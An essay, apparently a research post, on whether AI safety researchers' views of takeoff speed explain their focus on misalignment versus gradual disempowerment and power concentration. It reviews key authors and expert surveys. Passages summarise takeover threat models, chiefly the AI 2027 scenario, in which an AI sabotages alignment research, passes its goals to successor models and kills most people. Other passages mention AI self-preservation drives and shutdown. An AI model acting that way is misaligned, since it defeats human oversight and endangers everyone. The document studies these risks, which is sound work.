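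Two works from 2016 are closer to the later accounts. Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy* considered groups of automated companies that form self-sufficient sectors of the economy, much like the production web that Critch described in 2021. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagined an economy in which human minds copied into computers work too fast for ordinary people to compete. Competition would fill this economy mostly with short-lived copies of a few very productive people.

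People outside AI safety had similar ideas. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2018 that AI might replace human labour and multiply so quickly that people could no longer afford basic necessities, and that people might also be too weak to defend their property. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 paper by Mogul on failures that appear only when many systems interact.

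A change of opinion in 2018 can't have led to works published before then, but it could explain why they later got more attention. The early works are weak evidence that beliefs about takeoff affected how much an author wrote about a world without a single winner. Hanson, who had doubted since 2008 that one project would suddenly pull ahead, wrote a whole book about a world without a single winner. Bostrom thought a single winner was more likely than not, and devoted about a tenth of *Superintelligence* to multipolar scenarios. Two authors are far too few to establish a pattern, and Hanson is an economist who might have written about competition anyway.

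### The main works and their authors

The accounts also include two works from 2023. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks argued that evolutionary pressure would generally favour selfish AI systems, which might lead to human extinction. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell included the production web in a classification of large-scale risks from AI.

The table lists the main works since 2014. A dash marks authors with no known statement about takeoff speed.

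| Work | Authors, with background and first known activity | Coding | View of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Bostrom, philosopher, active by 2002 | Insider | Thought a single winner more likely than not |
| *Ascended Economy* (2016) | Alexander, blogger, active by 2016 | Insider | Sided with Christiano on some points in 2022 |
| *The Age of Em* (2016) | Hanson, economist, active by 2008 | Insider | Doubted a sudden local jump in 2008 |
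| *What failure looks like* (2019) | Christiano, alignment researcher, active by 2014 | Insider | Doubted abrupt change in 2014 |
| *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) | Dafoe, political scientist, active by 2016; Zwetsloot | Insider; probable newcomer | – |
| *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) | Critch, mathematician, active by 2012; Krueger, machine-learning researcher, active by about 2016 | Both insiders | Krueger expected superhuman AI within four years in 2026 |
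| *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) | Critch | Insider | Told both fast and slower versions |
| *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) | Hendrycks, machine-learning researcher | Hard case | – |
| Classification of large-scale risks (2023) | Critch; Russell, computer scientist, active by 2016 | Both insiders | – |
| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) | Kasirzadeh, Carnegie Mellon University | Probable newcomer | – |
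| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | Krueger; Kulveit, physicist; Ammann, Douglas, Turan and Duvenaud | Insider; hard case; four probable newcomers | Kulveit expects continuous change |
| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) | Hammond and 43 others | Not coded | – |
| *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) | Drago and Laine | Probable newcomers | – |
| *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) | Jedlička | Probable newcomer | – |

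Academics are hard to classify as insiders or newcomers because they can know about an idea long before they publish on it. Russell had a long career in AI before he founded a centre for safety research at Berkeley in 2016, so he only narrowly counts as an insider. In 2016 Hendrycks was studying how machine-learning models could recognise unfamiliar inputs, which counts as AI safety only on a broad definition. Dafoe is an insider because he drafted a paper on AI policy with Bostrom and Flynn in 2016, but his view of competition came from political science.

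### Critch and Krueger

Of the people in the table, Andrew Critch is the most likely to have moved from one camp to the other. According to his professional biography, he was a research fellow at MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded. He also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which opened in 2012 and teaches clear thinking. He therefore worked among the strongest defenders of fast takeoff, and later wrote one of the best-known accounts of a disaster in which no single AI takes over.

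But Critch did not present the production web as a consequence of changing his mind about takeoff. He gave a fast version of it as well as slower ones, so a reader could accept it and still expect a fast takeoff. His research interests suggest that he may have come to the subject another way. They include races between companies and nations, and open source game theory, which studies how programs behave when they can read one another's code. That field deals with several agents, and it is abstract enough to appeal to someone who enjoyed MIRI's kind of mathematics.

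Critch's estimate of the danger rose. In 2021 he put the chance of gradual extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and by 2024, as Kulveit and colleagues report, he gave a similar outcome a 50 percent chance. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first was a minimum. He thought four-fifths of the 2024 probability fell between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s. He had clearly not come to expect that everything would happen slowly, since an economy that stops needing people within a decade or so is gradual only compared with a takeover that lasts days.

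David Krueger worried about competition before he knew the argument about a rogue superintelligence. In 2026 he told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he had started out optimistic about technology. He began to see how AI might lead to mass surveillance, manipulation and automation, and how competitive pressure might push people to produce more and more without making anyone happier. Later he found people online who feared that a superintelligent AI would take over the world and kill everyone.

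Krueger found their argument compelling but too technical, and he still does. He agrees that an AI might ruthlessly pursue something other than human wellbeing because its designers made a mistake. But he thinks companies might also build such an AI on purpose, for instance to maximise profit, because it would outcompete the alternatives.

Krueger changed careers after revising his forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, rather than of how fast it would take off. Until he heard about deep learning in 2012, he thought AI was centuries away, and he was thinking mainly about collective action and how to organise society better. He then realised that superintelligence might be only a couple of decades off. He entered machine learning partly to find out whether the experts had a good reason not to worry, and found that they didn't. The change took him from social problems into technical research,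 whereas the takeoff explanation predicts the opposite move for someone who ended up writing about structural risk.

David Krueger's published research was a poor guide to his priorities. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *David Krueger*, from his time as an assistant professor at Cambridge, he calls preparing for advanced AI an "unprecedented global coordination challenge" and thinks technical research is unlikely to be decisive. Yet the four main interests he lists are technical, such as training a model to learn what people prefer and stopping an AI from manipulating its users. A reader who knew only that list would have thought he put misalignment first.

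Krueger does not connect gradual disempowerment with slow progress either. He told Mattila that superhuman AI would probably arrive within four years and superhuman robots within another four.

### Kulveit and his co-authors

Jan Kulveit comes closest to saying that a view of takeoff led to the new research. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he described a group he had founded in Prague after leaving Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He said much of the earlier work on AI safety had left out the complications of having many parties, on the assumption that the first really powerful AI would deal with them, either by telling people how to solve everything or by becoming so powerful that everyone followed it.

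Kulveit doubted that the world was "on this trajectory". If it was not, the interactions between many people and AI systems became important, so his group set out to study them. In one of its simple experiments, AI systems negotiate the sale of a car. The buyer's AI has to resist claims that the deal is amazing, although developers usually train these systems to be helpful and obedient.

Kulveit's testimony is valuable because he worked at Bostrom's institute and describes almost exactly the step in the argument that sets institutions aside. But he was looking back as a critic, and he did not say that he had ever expected a singleton himself. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), he already thought that people could end up completely powerless even if individual AI systems were almost perfectly aligned. He also wrote that researchers seldom revise their intuitions about sudden change, which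 makes it less likely that he had revised his own.

Jan Kulveit's training could explain both his view of takeoff and his choice of subject. *Jan Kulveit*, a profile from the AI safety training programme MATS, gives his background as physics and complex networks. People in those fields learn to study how large numbers of parts interact without describing each part in detail, and he told AXRP that the same approach might work for societies of people and AI systems. He also had a reason for studying several agents that would apply at any takeoff speed. One person's desires often conflict, so even a single AI serving a single human has to decide which to follow.

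Kulveit is also the hardest author to classify. In March 2018 he published a history of the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much AI safety work. He had presumably been involved in the movement for some time by then, but his posts from that year are mostly about how to organise it. He would probably be an insider if involvement in effective altruism counted, and a newcomer if the rule required earlier work on AI.

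David Duvenaud, a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours that he came to the subject partly by asking people at AI companies how an aligned AI would end up running a country or the world. He thought a government would demand a version that never refused its orders. According to Forethought, a research organisation, he had recently finished an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, so he had seen alignment work from the inside. He also called himself "reflexively fearful of the government", and someone with that attitude could worry about who controls AI without first deciding how fast it will improve.

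Duvenaud also had tenure, which he said had allowed him to move to a subject where most people disagreed with him and he might have no particular expertise. Most of his colleagues who thought human-level AI was possible and perhaps near had left for AI companies. The professors who remained were mostly sceptical, which left few people who were both convinced of the danger and free to spend years writing about it.

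Less is known about the other three authors' reasons. Nora Ammann worked with Kulveit in Prague and co-founded PIBBSS, a fellowship that applies ideas from the study of biological and social systems to AI safety. When *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, Ammann was also at ARIA, a British government research agency. Raymond Douglas was at Telic Research, and Deger Turan was at the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus. These affiliations don't show what they had once believed about takeoff.

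People seldom write down how their forecasts changed, so most of these authors' silence is weak evidence. Krueger's account is stronger evidence, because Mattila asked him how he came to found his current organisation and he answered at length without mentioning takeoff speed.

Hammond and colleagues say researchers had neglected the risks of many AI systems interacting because groups of interacting systems were rare and because researchers had not solved the problem of making even one advanced system safe. Neither reason is a belief in fast takeoff. By 2025 groups of AI agents were trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to military commanders, which made the subject more urgent. Interest could have grown for that reason even if nobody's view of takeoff had changed.

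### How many newcomers would chance predict?

Newcomers would have written most AI safety papers by 2025 even if their interests had been identical to those of insiders, simply because so many people had joined. Suppose the field is now *g* times as large as at the start of 2018, and a share *r* of its original members are still active. Insiders then make up *r*/*g* of the field. Headcounts depend heavily on who counts as an AI safety researcher, so it is safer to consider a range of growth rates than to rely on one figure:

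| Size compared with 2018 | Insiders if nobody left | Insiders if a third left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33% | 22% |
| 5 times | 20% | 13% |
| 10 times | 10% | 7% |

Excluding the report with 44 authors, the listed works from 2023 onwards have 13 different authors, of whom three are insiders, two are hard cases and eight are probable newcomers. Insiders make up 23 to 38 percent, depending on how the hard cases are classified. If the field grew fivefold and nobody left, insiders would be 20 percent of it, and a random group of 13 would include two or three. So newcomers are no more common among these authors than in the field as a whole, and they may be less common. If the field grew only threefold, a random group would include about four insiders, which is also within the observed range.

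The earlier works need a different comparison because fewer people had joined the field by then. A field that grew steadily to five times its size over seven years would be about 1.6 times as large after two, and insiders would still make up 63 percent of it. The four works from 2019 to 2021 have five different authors, and four of them are insiders, compared with about three expected by chance.

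These numbers are too small to show a real difference between the two groups. Widely read papers tend to come from people with some experience, so a slight surplus of insiders would be unsurprising. A different choice of works or a few appointments could also change the result. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that only 5 to 10 full-time equivalents work in one closely related area, which extends alignment to institutions, economies and cultures. It lists Kulveit and Turan's institute among those involved. In a group that small, one new researcher can change the share of newcomers by 10 percentage points or more.

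### Who started the ideas and who spread them?

Insiders started most of these ideas within AI safety, but none clearly did so after giving up belief in a fast takeoff. Hanson and Christiano doubted a sudden jump years before they wrote their accounts. Krueger and Dafoe were thinking about competition before they published on AI risk. Bostrom described a gradual loss of human values but still thought a single winner was likely. Critch might be an exception, given his years at MIRI, but he has not described such a change of mind in the work that made his account known.

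Even the argument about culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Rob Wiblin thought the most original part of the paper, owes something to an insider. Duvenaud told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that Kulveit had developed the argument, and in explaining it drew on Hanson's warning that cultures now drift without the competition that used to eliminate harmful ones.

Beliefs about takeoff may have had more influence on whether anyone took up these ideas than on who thought of them. Alexander described a self-sufficient automated economy in 2016, but alignment researchers debated the idea in detail only after Critch's essay in 2021. Kulveit and colleagues think two kinds of scenario had motivated most work on existential risk from AI: deliberate misuse, and abrupt action by misaligned systems seeking a decisive advantage. If they are right, an account that fitted neither would have had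 difficulty attracting interest, whoever wrote it.

Insiders and newcomers have spread the ideas together. Krueger now runs Evitable, which campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence. Duvenaud organised a workshop on what a stable civilisation might look like after human-level AI, and has been working with Gideon Futerman, a younger researcher, on a more detailed account of how people could lose control of aligned systems. Turan, Kulveit and others have been designing an index of disempowerment, with questions concrete enough for forecasters to answer. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where it reached researchers who don't read AI safety forums.

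Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine founded a company based on their essay, Workshop Labs, which Duvenaud advises. It plans to train AI assistants on what individual people know about their work, so that each person owns the system that might replace them. Duvenaud thinks this could preserve some of the workers' bargaining power for a while, but he has also warned the founders that it might speed up the process they fear.

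Most of the people spreading the ideas were probably not in AI safety before 2018, so they had no earlier priorities within the field to revise. Kulveit's group and Ammann's fellowship gave researchers from other disciplines a way into the field. The newcomers changed the field's membership but did not bring a rival tradition. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Bostrom, Hanson, Alexander and Christiano as its forerunners.

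## Do researchers' takeoff beliefs track the risks they rank highest?

The takeoff explanation predicts that researchers who expect a fast takeoff are more likely than their colleagues to put misalignment first. Testing this requires asking the same people about both subjects and comparing each person's answers. Separate totals can't show whether the two views are connected. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers expect a fast takeoff and 60 put misalignment first. The 60 could include all of the 40, which would fit the prediction, or none of them.

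Most surveys about AI risk are of machine-learning researchers in general, few of whom ever put misalignment first. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists only two surveys of experts in AI safety and governance.

### What safety researchers feared in 2020

The most relevant survey is from August 2020. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent it to 135 researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and other organisations, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked each person to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate the probability of five scenarios: a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, each of Christiano's two stories of failure, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. A sixth option covered everything else.

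The median probability for each named scenario was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and for "other" it was 20 percent. The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI taking control, and the median respondent gave them 50 percent in total. That exceeds the sum of the three medians because a respondent who strongly favours one scenario has a high total but hardly moves that scenario's median.

In 2020, misalignment was still the typical safety researcher's largest single worry, but fast takeover by one system made up only about a third of that worry, judging by the average answers. Most of the concern about misalignment was about scenarios that don't need a fast takeoff. This counts against the claim that concern about misalignment depends on believing in a fast takeoff, although it doesn't show what the same people would have thought ten years earlier.

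Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. Nearly two-thirds of them gave at least three scenarios 10 percent or less, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70 percent or more. Half of the answers for the fast, single-system scenario lay between 5 and 20 percent. Respondents were also unsure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

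### Did they stop believing in a fast takeoff?

Clarke and colleagues also report that 69 percent of respondents had lowered their probability for the fast, single-system scenario since their first year in the field. If all 75 answered, that is about 52 people, far more than have publicly described changing their minds. This is the best evidence collected so far that individual researchers changed their views on this subject.

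But it may not be evidence of doubt about fast takeoff, as Clarke and colleagues themselves warn. When people divide 100 percent among several scenarios, raising one scenario's share leaves less for the rest. Suppose someone in 2015 gave AI a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, with 6 of those 10 points coming from a fast takeover by one system. That scenario's share was 60 percent. If they read Christiano's stories in 2019 and added 10 points for slower kinds of failure, the fast scenario's share would fall to 30 percent, even though they still gave it a 6 percent chance of happening. Nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey report, so many respondents had probably revised their estimates in a similar way.

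The scenario also combines several claims, so someone could have lowered their probability because they doubted that AI would advance quickly, that one system would get ahead, or that its goals would be hostile. A fall from 20 to 15 percent counts the same as a fall from 80 to 5 percent.

The 69 percent figure has other limitations. Clarke and colleagues ran the survey only once, so respondents had to remember what they used to think. People who had left the field by 2020 are missing, and some may have left because they changed their minds. The published figure also combines insiders with people who entered in 2018 or later, some of whom may have had little time to change their minds.

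The survey measured what people thought was likely, not what they thought others should work on. In 2023 a commenter used the survey's probabilities to estimate that work on cooperation would be about half as valuable as difficult alignment research. Clarke doubted that the answers could support such a calculation, partly because better cooperation might make both misalignment and war less likely.

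To learn about motives more directly, the organisers asked respondents about arguments for working on AI risk, which they divided into "general" and "specific" ones. Some respondents disagreed with the distinction or misunderstood it, so the organisers could draw no clear conclusions.

They also didn't publish any question about takeoff itself, which comes up only through the word "quickly" in the description of one scenario. When Rob Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke answered that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios". The correlations could have been stronger if the organisers hadn't asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

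The weak correlations do not rule out a deeper belief, such as a view of takeoff, that divided respondents into camps. Answers that must add up to 100 percent constrain one another. If six shares vary by equal amounts, their average correlation has to be −0.2, whatever people believe. A real connection would have to appear as a departure from that figure, but a belief that raised the shares of some scenarios and lowered those of others could leave the average unchanged.

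People's jobs seem to have made some difference to which risks worried them. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the full, unpublished results, reports that people in government and policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried slightly more about failing to control what AI optimises. From the graphs, Alexander estimated the gap at roughly 10 versus 15 percent. This fits the rival explanation that people's interests shape their priorities, but the effect is small, and people might also choose their jobs because of the risks they fear most.

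Another survey of safety and strategy researchers from about the same time found much larger differences between employers. On average, respondents from MIRI put the risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended at 80 percent, and those from OpenAI put it at about 21 percent. Some of the strongest believers in a sudden jump worked at MIRI, so the takeoff explanation predicts this pattern. But MIRI would also have attracted people already worried about misalignment, and nobody can tell how much beliefs about takeoff contributed without knowing what each respondent believed.

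### Machine-learning researchers answered both questions

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts about both the risks they saw in machines as capable as people and how fast they expected developments to follow. AI Impacts has since asked much larger groups about both subjects.

The largest published round is from October 2023. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, analysed answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading machine-learning venues, about 15 percent of those they reached. One question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and, in less than five years, makes technological progress more than ten times as fast. It then asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the answers, and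 *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives those from 2016:

| How likely is the argument to be correct? | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In both years, 29 percent thought the argument more likely right than wrong. Other respondents estimated what would happen within two years of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the median estimate was a 20 percent chance of a dramatic acceleration in technology and a 10 percent chance of AI vastly better than people at all professions. Both medians were unchanged from 2016.

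Over the same period, the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose to 70 percent in 2023. Researchers' concern about AI can therefore grow while their expectations about an intelligence explosion stay the same. The comparison is loose because different people answered each time and AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include policy work.

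Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. It was followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79 percent), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools (73 percent), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people (73 percent) and worse economic inequality (71 percent). A group that mostly doubted the explosion argument therefore worried most about what people would do with AI and how it would affect society. The takeoff explanation predicts this, but the 29 percent who found the argument likely might have ranked the risks the same way.

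The main results present answers about takeoff and concern separately. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so anyone could compare them, but the comparison would have less statistical power than a survey of 2,778 people normally would. Each person received only one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, and 299 people answered the one on the feedback loop. About half of all participants rated the eleven concerns. If AI Impacts assigned these questions independently, only about 145 people both answered the feedback loop question and rated the concerns.

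Of those 145, about 42 would have found the argument likely and 68 unlikely. If people in both groups had a 50% chance of calling a given scenario a serious concern, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points between the groups. The comparison would therefore reveal a strong connection but could miss a moderate one. It would also be about machine-learning researchers, and the feedback-loop question doesn't cover whether one project would get far ahead.

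AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round from 2024, whose results were still to come in October 2025.

The 2023 answers also show why a survey has to ask about priorities separately from importance. AI Impacts gave participants computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an AI may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Fifty-four percent thought the argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31 percent thought working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

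### Newer surveys and the question they leave out

Field (2025) compared individual answers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The 111 respondents, about a tenth of those invited, rated their agreement with nine statements. Those who expected AI to remain a tool without its own goals also tended to think that risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI. Respondents who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

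These two clusters show that beliefs about what AI will be like go together with concern about it. But none of the nine statements was about takeoff speed. The two closest were about whether human-level AI is too far away to worry about and whether existing methods can produce it. Someone could agree or disagree with both and still expect either a fast or a slow takeoff. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers.

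In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues report how specialists rated research areas for importance and for how much $10 million could achieve. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 specialists they invited rated some of the 105 areas. Work on how AI agents interact ranked highly, but this may not show a turn towards multipolar risks. O'Brien and colleagues had deliberately left out governance and policy, so nobody could choose institutions over technical work. Some areas near the top of the list also had only three or four ratings.

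A much broader comparison comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's answers and reasons after each of the first two. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this first on the assumption that nobody took further precautions, and then assuming practical and cost-effective ones:

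| Risk | No further precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Misalignment clearly did not come first for this panel, but it wasn't far behind. The uncertainty range for power centralisation is 12 to 25 percent, so its narrow lead over misalignment could be chance. Some worry about misalignment is also counted under dangerous capabilities, a category that includes harm from misaligned systems. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

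Saeri and colleagues did not ask about takeoff, and most of their panel's work was outside AI safety. Each expert estimated probabilities only for risks they said they knew about, so the specialists on power and on misalignment were often different people. A difference between their average estimates may therefore partly reflect how worried each group tends to be.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an even larger poll, a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers. Existential threats were not what worried most of them. This survey also can't show whether the minority who did worry expected a fast takeoff.

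Interviews come closer to connecting takeoff beliefs with risk rankings. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Douglas and Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Twenty of the 25 researchers called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Asked why, 18 said in some form that it would amplify the other dangers of AI, and 17 feared that institutions and human understanding would fall behind.

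These answers suggest that expecting rapid progress doesn't lead people to focus on one particular risk. One interviewee thought the first group to automate research might gain permanent control, and saw this as a problem of power concentration. The paper's abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, although it appears in only 6 transcripts in the detailed count. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, and some of them were less worried about automated research. But doubting that something will happen is an obvious reason not to fear it. Field and colleagues also grouped their results by employer, not by each person's takeoff expectations.

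The only recent poll of the field that split priorities by a forecast used the arrival date of human-level AI rather than takeoff speed. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees which problems should get more or fewer resources. Of the 59 who agreed to publication, 43 wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

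This split shows that forecasts and priorities can be correlated within the field. But when human-level AI arrives is a separate question from how fast AI advances afterward. Someone might expect human-level AI in 2029 followed by a ten-year takeoff, or in 2045 followed by a takeoff lasting a week. Wanting to move resources to a problem is also different from ranking it as the greatest danger. A person who ranks misalignment first might not want to move more money to it because they believe it already gets most of the funding.

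The choice of attendees may also have affected the result. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had promoted essays arguing for more work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably formed their views earlier.

These are the main surveys side by side:

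| Survey | Question about takeoff | Comparison of risks | How the authors related the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | Only within one scenario | Probability of six options | Correlations between scenarios |
| Grace and colleagues | Yes | Concern about eleven scenarios | Separately, in the main results |
| Field | No | No | Correlations between beliefs |
| O'Brien and colleagues | No | Technical research areas only | Averages for each area |
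| Saeri and colleagues | No | 24 risks | Averages for each risk |
| Field and colleagues | Yes, in interviews | Partly | By employer |

The third prediction, that believers in a fast takeoff are more likely to put misalignment first, therefore remains untested among safety researchers. The surveys show that many researchers became less convinced of the classic scenario and that misalignment still made up a large share of researchers' concern. The surveys don't show whether those who became less convinced are the ones who now care more about structure or power.

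### What to ask instead

Sarma and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "takeoff" in different ways, so a useful survey would have to define or avoid it, and ask separately about speed and about who wins. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, for example, treats fast and slow takeovers by hostile AI as variants of one scenario, so a person's answer about that scenario would not reveal the speed they expect.

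Five questions would cover most of what is missing:

1. How long will it take to get from AI that can do nearly all AI research to AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work? Give a probability for less than a month, a month to a year, one to ten years, and longer.
2. How likely is it that one project will gain a decisive strategic advantage during that time?
3. If one does, how likely is it that its developers will have lost control of the AI?
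4. How would you divide 100 additional researchers among misalignment, misuse, power concentration and structural risk?
5. How would you divide them if you knew that the answer to the first question was less than a month? What if it was more than ten years?

The third question distinguishes fear of the AI from fear of its owners, and the fifth directly tests whether takeoff beliefs make a difference. If people would allocate the researchers the same way in both cases, those beliefs can hardly be the basis for their current priorities. Some might misjudge how they would react, so their answers to the first four questions would be a useful check.

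Small changes in a question's wording can change survey answers. In 2023, one group of machine-learning authors gave a median 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A different group gave a median 10 percent chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because any such loss of control would itself result from AI advances. Testing more than one version of each question would show whether an apparent link between takeoff beliefs and priorities depended on the wording.

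A survey would need about 85 respondents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between two answers, and about 194 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. The 2020 survey had almost 85.

A correlation would not show which belief came first. Field's method could help. Participants rated the nine statements, read a randomly chosen text, then rated the statements again. One text was from Aschenbrenner's essay predicting very rapid progress. A similar experiment could give some researchers the best case for a fast takeoff and others the best case for a slow one, then ask everyone to divide the 100 researchers. If the texts changed people's forecasts but not their priorities, the forecasts would probably not be driving the priorities, at least in the short run.

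An experiment of that kind can't show why someone chose a career in 2005. To measure slower changes, researchers would have to survey the same people every year or two, record when each entered the field, and keep contacting those who leave it.

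## Did priorities move back when fast takeoff regained support?

Surveys of AI safety researchers are too rare to show whether belief in a fast takeoff rose in 2025 and 2026. Published forecasts are a rougher guide, but they suggest the idea at least became prominent again. If belief in a fast takeoff had once made misalignment the first priority, work on competition, institutions and power should then have become a lower priority.

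### Who expected a fast takeoff?

The most widely discussed forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-writers published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by December. China steals OpenBrain's model and stays a few months behind. When OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is sabotaging alignment research, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the writers thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing, the AI trains its successors to share its goals, and by 2030 it has killed almost everyone. In the other ending, a pause of a few months is enough to produce an AI that seems aligned, though a small group may hold most of the power.

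Going from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, but it would leave governments very little time to respond. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said his team had made numerical forecasts of how fast AI would improve but had nothing equivalent for alignment. The AI in the scenario is misaligned largely because misalignment was the team's median view when it started, so even here the fear of misalignment did not come from the takeoff forecast.

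*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes explosions in AI capability by whether AI improves only its own software, chip technology as well, or the whole process of making and running AI, including chip production. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company, because it needs no new factories. An explosion that involved the whole supply chain would spread power across many countries and industries. Davidson and Hadshar went on to co-write the report on AI-enabled coups, so their work on fast takeoff led them to study who controls AI as well as AI's goals.

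Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that people will get only one chance to align a superintelligence, since a failure would leave nobody to try again. MacAskill criticised the book for relying on sudden, large jumps in capability. His objection was about whether progress would be continuous enough for developers to learn from slightly weaker systems first. He accepted that AI could advance very quickly, and had just co-written a paper about how it might. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he expected everyone to die even if progress came through many small innovations, so he would not accept that his conclusion needs a jump.

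Kokotajlo also argued that takeoff would be fast by Christiano's measure. He thought superintelligence was only a few years away and that world output would double in a year or less once it existed. If the first one-year doubling began in 2031, a four-year doubling would have to begin by 2027 for the takeoff to count as slow. Weaker AI would probably not have spread through the economy quickly enough for that. By this argument, a takeoff can count as fast because superintelligence arrives soon, even without a jump in capability or a single winner.

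Few of these writers had changed their minds. Yudkowsky never stopped expecting a fast takeoff, and Kokotajlo was already arguing in 2019 that one project might gain a decisive advantage. Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* attracted far more attention than the team's median expectation, and that many readers came to think AI "could happen quickly". That belief is mostly about when powerful AI will arrive. There is much less evidence that researchers who stopped expecting a fast takeoff in the 2010s came to expect one again.

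### The forecasters expected AI sooner but a slower takeoff

Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts several times since *AI 2027*. Its original method was to estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next without AI's help, then divide that time by how much AI would speed them up. In an example Lifland gave from memory, a step that would take people three years takes about seven months if AI makes research five times as fast.

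The newer method focuses on *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Lifland explained that even unlimited coding labour might speed up progress only about 15-fold, because a company has limited chips for running experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. It also helps produce better AI, which has better taste, so progress might be self-reinforcing.

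Whether it does depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If a tenfold gain in software efficiency makes research 100 times as productive, and the next tenfold gain needs 30 times as much research, that gain will come sooner than the last one. If it needs 300 times as much, it will take longer, and the explosion will gradually end unless the company gets more chips.

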